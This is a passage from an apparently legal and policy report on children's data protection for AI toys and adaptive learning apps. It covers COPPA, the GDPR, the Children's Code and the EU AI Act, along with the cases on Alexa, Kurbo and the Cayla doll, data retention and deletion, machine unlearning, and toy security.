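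Before the 2025 amendments, an operator that relied on the internal-operations exception did not have to give any notice. Its online notice must now list the internal operations for which it collects identifiers and explain how it prevents other uses. Some companies objected that such detail would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The FTC answered that general categories are enough and that an operator can describe its safeguards broadly, for example by mentioning staff training and separate storage. The notice for the free web version could state that the maker uses a cookie number to remember settings and fix faults, and that its marketing staff cannot access the number.

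COPPA also limits personalisation by barring operators from requiring more data than is reasonably necessary for an activity. The FTC describes this as an outright prohibition, so a parent's consent does not lift it. For example, the operator of a toy bear may not require a child to name her school before the bear finishes a story. The FTC considered stating that an "activity" can be an entire service, but it left the term undefined after commenters disagreed about the effects. What is necessary depends on the facts, and kidSAFE, a safe harbour programme, told the FTC that operators assess it feature by feature. An auditor could do the same.

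### Profiling and automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance, health, interests or behaviour. A learning app is profiling a child when it uses her wrong answer to calculate a 16% chance that she can add fractions, but not when it only stores the answer. The bear's software is probably profiling too when it turns one remark into the note "gets stomach aches", because it infers something about the child's health.

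Profiling is lawful if the controller has a lawful basis and follows the GDPR's principles. Article 22 adds stricter rules for solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can ask for human involvement, give their view and contest the outcome.

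Recital 71 adds that such a measure "should not concern a child", but the EU's data protection regulators concluded in joint guidelines in 2018 that this does not ban every significant automated decision about a child. They reasoned that Article 22 itself makes no distinction between adults and children, and that a recital cannot create a ban that the article lacks. They still advised that companies should not, as a rule, use Article 22's exceptions for decisions about children, but accepted that some may be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare.

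The UK has loosened these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles permit most solely automated decisions with significant effects if the company tells people about them and lets them obtain human review and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special category data. A decision counts as solely automated if no person has a meaningful part in it.

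Mondaq reports that the ICO's guidance of 15 May 2026 accepts that companies may profile children but tells them to avoid it "wherever possible". The guidance also warns that profiling can harm a child even when no significant decision follows, because children are easier to influence than adults. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI, which will include good practice on children's data.

Under the Children's Code, profiling must be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on that takes account of the child's best interests. The company must also protect the child from harmful effects, such as a feed of content that damages their health. It does not have to offer a switch for profiling that is essential to the service the child wants. For example, if a maths app needs to profile a child's answers to choose suitable exercises, its maker may leave that profiling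 on. Using the same answers to recommend paid courses is a separate purpose and needs its own switch, set to off by default.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to profiling that relies on legitimate interests or a public task. If someone objects, the controller must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the objection is to direct marketing, the controller must always stop using the data for that purpose, including any related profiling. The right does not cover profiling that relies on a contract or on consent, but a parent can withdraw consent.

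COPPA has no equivalent of Article 22. As Addae and colleagues note, it does not explicitly let anyone challenge an automated decision. An American parent who disagrees with the maths app's assessment of her son can ask to see his data, have it deleted or stop further collection, but COPPA gives her no right to have a person reconsider the result.

### Updating a learner model from three answers

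In the earlier example, the maths app's estimate that a ten-year-old could add fractions fell from 60% to 16% after one wrong answer. Bayesian knowledge tracing usually also allows for learning during practice. Suppose the app assumes that a child who lacks the skill has a 10% chance of acquiring it from each exercise. Before the next question, the estimate rises to

0.16 + 0.84 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24.

The child answers the next question correctly. With the same 10% chance of a slip and 20% chance of a lucky guess as before, the new estimate is

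(0.24 × 0.9) / (0.24 × 0.9 + 0.76 × 0.2) ≈ 0.59.

The app repeats both steps after each answer.

| Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| Right | 24% | 59% | 63% |
| Right | 63% | 88% | 90% |

Adaptive products often treat a skill as mastered at 95%, so at 90% the app would set another fractions exercise. If the third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have ended at 26%. Because one answer can change the estimate this much, it is adequate for choosing the next question but a poor basis for a lasting decision. The calculation also does not distinguish a child who misread the question, or handed the tablet to a younger brother, from one who cannot add fractions.

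### Three decisions based on the estimate

A learning app profiles a child when it predicts what she can do in order to choose her next exercise. The app decides automatically, but the effect is normally too small for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. An exercise that is too easy takes only a minute or two, and the app can correct its mistake after the child's next answer. The effect could become significant if the app kept her on easy material for a school year, because she might never reach topics that her classmates had covered. The maker should have the app regularly try harder questions and let a teacher override its choices.

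Suppose the app alerts a teacher when its estimate for a child stays below 30% for two weeks. Calculating the estimate and selecting the child are both profiling. The alert alone is unlikely to be a significant decision if the teacher looks at the child's work and decides what to do. The alert should include the answers behind the estimate, since a warning alone gives the teacher little to review.

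Placing a child in a lower set is very likely a significant decision, because the set can determine what she learns and, in England, may later affect whether she takes the foundation tier of GCSE maths, which caps her grade at 5. If the app assigns the set without a teacher's judgment, Article 22 applies in the EU, and its exceptions offer little help. Automatic placement will rarely be necessary for a contract, and parents may not feel free to refuse consent when their child's school asks for it. National law could authorise the practice, but only with suitable safeguards.

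Article 22 may still apply when a teacher approves every placement. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it when deciding how to treat someone. If a school accepts every set the app recommends, the maker's calculation could be such a decision. The teacher needs other evidence, such as classwork, and the authority and time to disagree. In the UK, an automatic placement could be lawful with the newer safeguards, but the school would still have to tell parents and review the placement if they contest it.

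### Memory and prompts to keep playing

A talking toy can use the same saved fact for different purposes. For example, a toy bear might store what a child says so that it can continue a conversation she started. If the maker also uses her worries to persuade her to play for longer, that is a separate purpose, which the notice must describe and which needs its own justification under the GDPR. The maker could enforce this distinction in software by letting the conversation feature read saved facts and blocking the notification feature from reading them.

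In 2024 the FTC proposed to restrict prompts under two of COPPA's consent exceptions. The proposal would have barred operators from using identifiers collected for internal operations to contact a specific person in order to "encourage or prompt use" of a service. It would have applied a similar limit to the exception for answering a child's request more than once, such as a request for a weekly puzzle. That exception lets an operator keep the child's and parent's contact details for this purpose after notifying the parent.

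Supporters of the FTC's proposed limits on engagement techniques argued that these techniques exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities. Most commenters opposed the limits, saying they would also cover homework reminders and messages telling children it was their turn in a game. Several thought the limits would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union added that Congress had expressly told the FTC to allow repeated replies to a child's request. The FTC abandoned the proposal as overly broad.

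COPPA therefore contains no general ban on streaks, countdowns or notifications. The operator still needs consent or an exception to collect the data these features use, and it may not use contact details collected for the weekly puzzle to advertise a new game. The FTC also warned that it could use section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, against companies that encourage prolonged use in ways that increase risks to children. This power is broad but gives designers little guidance. The FTC did not adopt one commenter's more specific suggestion, which covered timers, countdowns and trackers that reward a child for staying on a service or visiting often.

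The Children's Code deals with the issue more directly in its standard on detrimental use, which advises companies not to use personal data to encourage children to stay engaged, for example by offering personalised rewards for extended play. A company could easily defend a reminder that a teacher has set ten questions for Friday, but it would find it much harder to justify a warning that a streak ends in two hours, particularly if the app sends the warning when that child is most likely to respond.

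Data protection law has a gap where persuasion is not personalised. If a toy bear tells every child "Don't go yet, I'll be lonely", its maker has not used anyone's personal data to choose those words, so the rules on profiling do little to restrict them. Consumer law or the EU AI Act may still apply.

### Advertising

Contextual advertising depends on what a user is looking at now, while behavioural advertising uses a record of what the user has done over time. An advert for calculators beside a maths exercise is contextual. An advert for dinosaur toys is behavioural if the maker of an AI toy bear chose it because a child had talked to the bear about dinosaurs for a month.

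COPPA permits contextual advertising without consent if the operator collects only an identifier and uses it only for internal operations. Critics told the FTC that contextual systems now use AI and inferences about users, so they increasingly resemble targeted advertising. One argued that contextual adverts do not need an identifier. Defenders replied that these adverts pay for free children's content and that a consent requirement would hurt small companies most. The FTC kept its position and is relying on the new notice requirement to help detect misuse. This is a weak check because a general statement in a notice will not show whether an advertising supplier has kept the identifier for another purpose.

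Under COPPA, an operator may show a child behavioural advertising only if a parent opts in, and it may not deny the service to a child whose parent refuses. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, argued that the ban on collecting more data than an activity needs should rule out common advertising trackers on children's sites, even with a parent's consent. The FTC responded that it had not intended to ban behavioural advertising where a parent agrees.

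In Europe, a company would struggle to justify behavioural advertising to children on any basis except consent. In its 2026 guidance, the ICO accepts that companies can use children's data for direct marketing, but it advises them to avoid or limit this and says selling data is unlikely to be a compelling reason to share it. The Children's Code also requires a separate privacy setting for behavioural advertising that funds a service.

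The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms, which are services that store and publicly distribute what their users post. Since February 2024, Article 28 has banned these platforms from showing a user adverts based on profiling when they are aware with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, even if a parent consents. The article exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. The Act does not apply in the UK.

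The bear and the maths app fall outside Article 28 because each answers one family in private and publishes nothing. If the bear's maker added a public gallery where children posted stories, the gallery could be an online platform unless it was only a minor feature of the service. The ban would also apply to a video site or app store that advertised the bear to minors. EU consumer law separately bans adverts that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, so the bear may not say "Ask Mummy to get my new friend", whether or not it uses data about the child.

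### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, whether or not they use personal data. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give as examples a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Significant harm is a high threshold, and a single notification about a streak would not meet it.

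Since the same date, Article 5 has also banned AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include features of a face or voice. It does not cover inferring frustration from the words a pupil types. The Commission's guidelines distinguish between a person who chooses a language app at home and a pupil whose school requires it. If the maths app inferred boredom from a child's face, a family could still buy it, but a school could not make pupils use that feature. A nursery could not use a version of the bear that inferred children's moods from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

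Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which are lawful but require measures such as risk management, logs and human oversight. In education, these include evaluating learning outcomes, even if only to steer the learning process, and assessing what level of education someone should receive. A maths app that picks exercises for pupils in school will probably be high-risk, and one that recommends ability sets almost certainly will be. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never one that profiles people. Emotion recognition outside schools is also listed, so the bear would be high-risk at home if it judged moods from voices.

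The EU has delayed these duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the duties for the listed uses, including education, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

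The amendments did not delay the bans on exploiting children or inferring pupils' emotions. They added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the new bans start on 2 December 2026.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companions

On 11 September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. None is mainly a toy maker, but a toy that remembers a child and talks like a friend raises many of the same questions.

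The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to explain how it makes money from user engagement, enforces age limits and processes what users type. It also covered how companies test for harm and use or share personal information from conversations. These questions link a companion's design to its income, a connection that reviewing privacy notices alone would miss. A maker that earns more when a child talks for longer has a reason to use memory to keep the child engaged, even if it first added the feature to improve conversation.

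Such studies often take years to produce a public report, according to DLA Piper (2025). In June 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report was still to come and could give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes. The agency also planned to use it to help decide how to enforce the law against chatbot companies, though Ferguson signalled a cautious approach. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings since. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* concerns a separate investigation that became public on 30 September 2026.

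### Learning gains, emotional inference and lasting labels

Reasonable evidence supports adapting lessons to each pupil. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) reviewed 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, which adjust their help to a learner's answers, and found a median improvement of 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 75th percentile. The gains were far smaller on standardised tests than on tests designed to match the lessons. Pane and colleagues (2014) ran a large randomised trial of an algebra course that combined a textbook with adaptive software. They found no significant effect in the first year, but high school pupils gained about eight percentile points in the second. Because the trial tested the whole course, it cannot show how much of that gain came from adaptation. Given these results, a buyer should expect modest gains.

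These results also do little to justify broader profiling. A tutoring system needs a child's recent answers and an estimate for each skill, but it does not need to record that she seems anxious or to keep an estimate made when she was eight until she is 14.

The evidence for reading feelings from outward signs is weak, although supporters of emotional inference hope that software could notice a frustrated or distressed child before an adult does. Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on facial expressions and found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not. Voices can mislead too, since a child with a cold may sound sad. A false note that a child is "often anxious" could worry parents, change how a teacher treats the child and count as health data. For safety, a maker could have a toy respond to a clear statement such as "someone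 hurt me" without estimating the child's mood, but the maker would still need a careful plan for who sees the alert.

Teachers labelled pupils before adaptive software existed, and their judgments can also be unfair. Connolly and colleagues (2019) studied maths sets in English secondary schools and found that nearly a third of pupils were in a higher or lower set than their earlier test results warranted. Black pupils were more likely than white pupils to be in a set that was too low. A learner model could help a teacher notice such a mistake. It could also make an old judgment seem more precise than it is, because "26%" looks more objective than a teacher's remark even when it is based on three answers.

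The maths app could reduce this risk by showing how many answers support each estimate and when the child gave them. It could also reset an estimate to "not enough evidence" after a few months without practice, and let the child take a short test to replace a result she thinks is wrong. These measures would keep most of the benefit of adaptation, since an out-of-date estimate is little help in choosing the next exercise.

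## Training AI on children's data, keeping it and deleting it

When a six-year-old tells the example bear that Ella pushed her, the maker needs the recording for a few seconds to produce a reply. It may want to keep the recording longer to improve its speech recognition, because children pronounce words differently from adults. Its language-model supplier may also want the conversation to train a model it sells to other customers. A parent who agrees to the recording being used for a reply has not necessarily agreed to either kind of training.

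### Consent to training

The maker of the talking bear described earlier needs a parent's separate consent before a supplier trains its own models on a child's conversations, because the bear can talk without that training. This follows from the FTC's 2025 statement that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies, are not integral" to a service. The FTC made this statement in its explanation of the amendments, not in the Rule itself, so a court could give it less weight.

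The statement covers only disclosures to other companies. Elsewhere in the document, the FTC accepts that an operator may keep children's information to improve its own service if its online notice states this purpose, the business need and a time limit. The bear's maker can therefore probably train its own speech recogniser under the ordinary consent, if its notices describe the training. It is less clear whether the maker may turn away a parent who objects. COPPA bars an operator from requiring more data than an activity needs, but the maker could argue that it must collect the recording anyway to answer the child. The Rule also does not settle whether a contractor that trains a speech model only for the bear is supporting the toy's internal operations.

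Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, lists other questions that the FTC left open:

- whether the consent requirement covers training on data collected before the amendments took effect
- what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after a model has learned from the data
- how the duty to delete applies to training data

Under the GDPR, improving speech recognition is a separate purpose from answering a child, so it needs its own lawful basis. A toy maker could claim legitimate interests, since better recognition helps children too. It would have to explain why it could not instead use recordings of paid child volunteers, made with their parents' agreement. Some of the toy's recordings will also mention illness, and legitimate interests alone cannot justify using health data. An optional setting that stays off until a parent gives explicit consent is much easier to defend.

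### The Amazon Alexa case

The main American case on keeping children's recordings for training concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon launched a smart speaker for children in May 2018, and more than 800,000 children got their own Alexa profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Alexa saved every request as both a recording and a transcript. By default Amazon kept them forever, even if the child had not used the profile for years.

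Amazon gave three reasons for keeping the recordings: to respond to children's commands, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government answered that Alexa needed a recording for only a few seconds to respond, and that neither of the other purposes required Amazon to keep it forever. The complaint does not specify how long Amazon could lawfully have kept a recording for training. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said in the FTC announcement that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "certainly not to train their algorithms". Levine and the government both objected to permanent storage, so the case does not establish that a company may never train on children's voices.

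The government also accused Amazon of mishandling deletion. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript in other storage and continued using it to improve its products. The play button and the text disappeared from the parent's screen, which suggested that both files had been deleted. Amazon also failed to delete some users' location data. It considered the problem fixed in October 2018 but was still finding deletion errors in early 2022.

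Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching the children's service, had required verifiable parental consent and had given parents tools to delete recordings. These tools included automatic deletion after three or 18 months, which Amazon introduced in September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information. But COPPA requires operators to delete data they no longer need, even if no parent asks.

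Amazon agreed to pay $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) also requires the company to:

- find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless the parent asks to keep it or the child returns
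- delete all the personal information that Alexa collected from a child when a parent asks
- stop using deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes AI models
- publish its reasons for keeping voice data and the ways to have it deleted
- run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years

The ban on reusing deleted information has a large exception, which lets Amazon keep using any model it built before deleting the data. A speech recogniser already trained on a child's voice could therefore stay in use.

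### Kurbo and the destruction of models

A year earlier, the FTC obtained a harsher remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their data without parental permission. National Law Review's *FTC Settles Children’s Privacy Case with WW (formerly Weight Watchers)* reports the government's claim that hundreds of children got past the age screen and later changed their stated ages to under 13.

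The companies paid $1.5 million and had 30 days to delete the data they had collected unlawfully, according to Millar and Marshall. The order, as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022), also required them to destroy every model or algorithm built "in whole or in part" from the data of children who used the app. Because of the words "in part", they would have to destroy a model even if most of its training data came from adults.

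Only some later orders have followed Kurbo. In May 2023 the FTC required Edmodo, an education platform, to destroy models built with children's data that it had collected without consent from parents or authorisation from schools. The Alexa settlement, reached the same month, did not require Amazon to destroy existing models. This may be because the government accused Kurbo and Edmodo of collecting data without valid permission, but accused Amazon of keeping data too long and failing to delete it. None of the orders states this distinction as a rule.

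The FTC has also used the remedy outside children's privacy, requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 to delete facial recognition models built from images of its customers. A law firm's review on Mondaq suggests that the agency paid less attention to personal information in model training in 2025, although protecting minors remained a priority. The FTC could still seek the remedy, so a toy maker that trains a model on recordings before it has valid consent risks losing the model as well as the recordings.

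### How long companies may keep children's data

Before the 2025 amendments, COPPA already barred operators from keeping children's information longer than reasonably necessary, and the government relied on that rule against Amazon. The amendments explicitly prohibit keeping it indefinitely. They also require operators to have a written retention policy that states why they collect the information, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. Operators must publish the policy in their online notice. A company-wide policy is enough if it covers children's data and meets these requirements.

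Businesses asked the FTC to allow permanent storage for fraud prevention, saved game scores and products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it said an operator may keep data for a specific period after a child last uses the service or a subscription ends, if the policy explains why. The Rule sets no maximum period, and the FTC rejected EPIC's proposal to limit retention to what is necessary and proportionate for the service a family requested. An operator could therefore write "five years" in its policy but would have to defend that period if challenged. Data Protection Report considers routine audits of deletion unlikely but notes that regulators have begun to fine companies for keeping too much data when a security incident exposes the practice.

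The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. Article 13 requires the company to tell people the retention period or, if that is not possible, how it decides on one.

No regulator has prescribed periods for AI toys. The bear's maker could start with these:

| Data | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | Until the bear has replied, and at most one minute | The maker needs it only for transcription |
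| Transcript | 30 days | Parents can review recent talks, and staff can investigate complaints |
| Memory summary | Six months for each fact, unless the child mentions it again | Facts about a young child soon go out of date |
| Recordings for training, if a parent opts in | 12 months | This covers one yearly round of training |
| Model supplier's logs | None, or 30 days if the supplier checks for abuse | The supplier has no other need for the conversations |
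| Backups | 35 days | The maker has time to notice a failure and recover |
| Unused child profile | 12 months after last use, with a warning to the parent a month earlier | Children put toys away and return to them |
| Record of parental consent | Five years after the account closes | The US government generally has five years to seek civil penalties |

Retention periods can add up. If the maker deletes a transcript after 30 days, the last backup containing it may remain for another 35, so the policy should give 65 days as the maximum. Remembered facts can stay in the supplier's logs even longer, because the bear resends them with every prompt and each prompt starts a new 30-day period.

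The maker of the example maths app has a reason to keep data longer, since a teacher may want to compare this year's work with last year's. It could keep individual answers until the end of the following school year, then delete them along with the estimates it calculated from them.

### A request to delete a child's data

Under COPPA, a parent can have a child's information deleted at any time. Article 17 of the GDPR gives the right to erasure to the child, and a parent can exercise it on a young child's behalf. The right applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data, when it used the data unlawfully, or when someone withdraws the consent the company relied on and the company has no other lawful basis. The company may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

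Article 17 of the GDPR includes a ground for erasing data collected through online services offered directly to children. A regulator could read this ground narrowly, as covering only data collected with consent under Article 8, or more broadly. Recital 65 says the right to erasure matters particularly when people consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and that they can still use it as adults. A 20-year-old could therefore ask the maker of an AI toy to erase what she said to it at six.

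Suppose the girl's father asks the maker to delete everything. Under the GDPR the maker normally has one month to respond. After confirming that he is her parent, it would have to deal with each copy:

1. Raw audio: the maker should have none left from ordinary conversations. It still has to check for recordings that engineers set aside to investigate faults or train the speech recogniser.
2. Transcript: the maker deletes it from the parent app and from every other database, including any that its product team uses. Amazon failed at this step.
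3. Memory summary: the maker deletes both the child's words and its own conclusions, such as "gets stomach aches". Addae and colleagues note that users' data can also remain in caches and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The bear might use embeddings to find relevant memories, so deleting the readable note alone would not be enough.
4. Backups: removing one family from a backup is often impractical. The ICO accepts that data may stay there until the company overwrites it, as long as nobody uses it in the meantime. The maker should keep a list of deleted account numbers and apply it again whenever it restores a backup, or the girl's profile would come back.
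5. Supplier logs: the maker passes the request to its speech, model and analytics suppliers and asks them to confirm deletion. A court can interfere with this step. In 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months.
6. Model weights: if the maker or a supplier trained a model on the girl's conversations, deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them.

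The maker should then tell the father what it has deleted, when the last backup will expire and whether it used any of the data for training.

### Why removing data from a model is hard

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights. Training on the sentence about Ella changes many of them very slightly, and later examples change them again. Engineers therefore cannot erase the sentence by picking out particular weights. The only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which can take weeks and cost millions of dollars for a large model.

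A maker could reduce this cost by training 20 small models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. One deletion request would then affect only one model. But if 50 families a month made requests, with their data spread at random among the models, the expected share of models needing retraining would be

1 − (19/20)^50 ≈ 0.92.

The maker would have to retrain nearly all of them every month.

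Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen the data, without retraining it. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight of these methods on models with seven billion weights, trying to make them forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. However, tests for whether a text had been in the training data still revealed a serious privacy leak with all but one method. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks and handled repeated deletion requests poorly, and a toy maker would receive such requests repeatedly.

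Some apparent forgetting is also reversible. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each weight with only four bits. Companies often compress models this way to cut running costs, so a toy maker could accidentally restore deleted information by compressing an "unlearned" model to fit in a toy.

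The bear can remember Ella without a model being trained on her data, because its memory is a note in a database that the maker adds to each prompt. The maker should not train language models on family conversations at all. If it trains a speech recogniser on recordings from parents who opted in, it should record which files went into each version and leave out deleted ones when it next retrains. Before parents agree, it should explain that deleting a recording won't remove its effect on the recogniser until then.

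### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The right to erasure applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training set, or of obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, is insignificant. The assessment must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

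A company that claims its model is anonymous has to provide evidence, and regulators decide case by case. The company would have a fairly good argument for a speech recogniser trained on thousands of children, because it only turns new audio into text. The argument would be weaker for a language model trained on a toy bear's transcripts of children's speech, since it could repeat a child's words to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this risk in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages it had memorised from its training data, in part by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

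Under the opinion, European regulators can also fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, order it to delete part of the training data or, if lesser measures would not be enough, order it to delete the model. This last remedy is similar to the one in Kurbo. A company that uses someone else's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it, so the bear's maker should ask its supplier about this before signing a contract. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training was unlawful.

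### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In its opinion, the Board accepts that legitimate interests can justify training on personal data, but only after a company has weighed them against the interests of the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that the article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. A model supplier that saw only a device number and a child's words might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

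Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the EU's member states explicitly opposed the training article, although the EU's data protection bodies had supported it if the law added safeguards. By October the member states had changed their minds. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on 21 October, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it includes the article, now numbered 88bis, and covers operating AI as well as developing it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states did reject the narrower definition of personal data.

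The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would let AI companies' commercial interests override people's rights almost automatically. It says the safeguards the member states added, including the right to object, merely repeat existing duties. KIberblick describes a smaller change, since AI companies often rely on legitimate interests already and the article would settle a legal dispute about whether they may. If the final law dropped the balancing test in Article 6, which gives particular weight to a child's interests, a toy maker could train on children's conversations unless the parents objected.

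The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate a common text. Until a new law takes effect, the current GDPR applies to any training on the bear's conversations with children in Ireland and Germany. The proposal would not change the UK GDPR.

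## Securing the toy, the app and the stored conversations

The example bear's maker keeps transcripts for 30 days and remembered facts for six months. These short retention periods limit what a thief can take, but the data still describes a child in detail. It can leak on the way to the maker's servers, through the apps and websites that families and staff use, or from the servers and suppliers that store it. Toy makers have made mistakes at each point, most of which had cheap, well-known fixes.

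### The Bluetooth link

My Friend Cayla was a doll that answered children's questions using a phone or tablet connected over Bluetooth. In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council hired a consultancy, Bouvet, to test Cayla, a similar robot called i-Que, and Hello Barbie. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) reports that Cayla and i-Que had no security measures for pairing. Any phone in range could connect if the toy was on and no other device was using it. The phone treated the toy as a hands-free headset, so the phone's owner could listen through the toy's microphone without special equipment.

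In the open, a phone could connect to the toys from up to 13 metres away, or from 20 metres if it had connected before. Double glazing cut these distances to about one metre and five metres, but a phone that was already connected picked up understandable speech from ten metres beyond the window. Bouvet used ordinary phones, and stronger equipment might have worked from further away.

Bouvet suggested adding a button to the toy that a person had to press before a new phone could pair. A random passkey would be safer, because a child might press the button by accident. Hello Barbie did not use Bluetooth, and its microphone recorded only while someone pressed a button on the doll. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) concluded that two of the three toys had "practically no embedded security". In Britain, the consumer group Which? (2017) found that strangers could talk to a child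 through four connected toys, including i-Que and the Furby Connect.

Suppose the example bear uses Bluetooth only during set-up, to receive the family's wifi password from the parent app. It should pair with a new phone only for a minute or two after a parent presses a button inside the battery compartment, then switch Bluetooth off.

### How Germany and France dealt with Cayla

Germany banned Cayla in February 2017 under Section 90 of its Telecommunications Act, which prohibited objects that are disguised as something else and particularly suitable for secretly listening to people or taking pictures of them. The network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), worked with distributors to take the doll off the market. It did not ask them who had bought one and planned no proceedings against parents, but it left any criminal charges to prosecutors.

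The ban depends on what a device can do, so the regulator did not need to show that anyone had spied on a child. The ban also covers listening by parents. In November 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur banned children's watches that let parents listen in through an app, after finding that some parents had used them to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons.

The ban is now in section 8 of the TDDDG, Germany's law on data protection in digital services. It matters for the example bear, a plush toy with a microphone inside. Encryption alone would not settle whether the ban covers the bear, since the maker's servers could still receive speech without anyone in the room noticing. The microphone light and hold-to-talk button suggested earlier would help, and the parent app should not offer live listening.

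France used data protection law instead. Its regulator, the CNIL, inspected the toys online in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to their maker, Genesis Industries, according to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*. CMS's *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018) reports that the CNIL found a stranger could connect to the doll from nine metres away, even from outside the building, and speak to the child through it. Genesis had also failed to tell families that it sent data outside the EU. The CNIL's formal notice gave the company two months to comply and imposed no fine.

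The CNIL later closed the case. IAPP reports that Genesis had dealt with several of the problems, that the CNIL checked the company's claims, and that using the toys no longer involved processing covered by French data protection law.

### The home network

A toy on the family's wifi shares the network with laptops, televisions and visitors' phones. Bouvet found that the apps for Cayla and i-Que encrypted most of their traffic but sent weather questions as plain text, which anyone who intercepted the connection could read. A child asking about the weather may name the town where she lives. The remedy is to encrypt every connection, including those to minor suppliers, and to have the toy verify that it has reached the right server.

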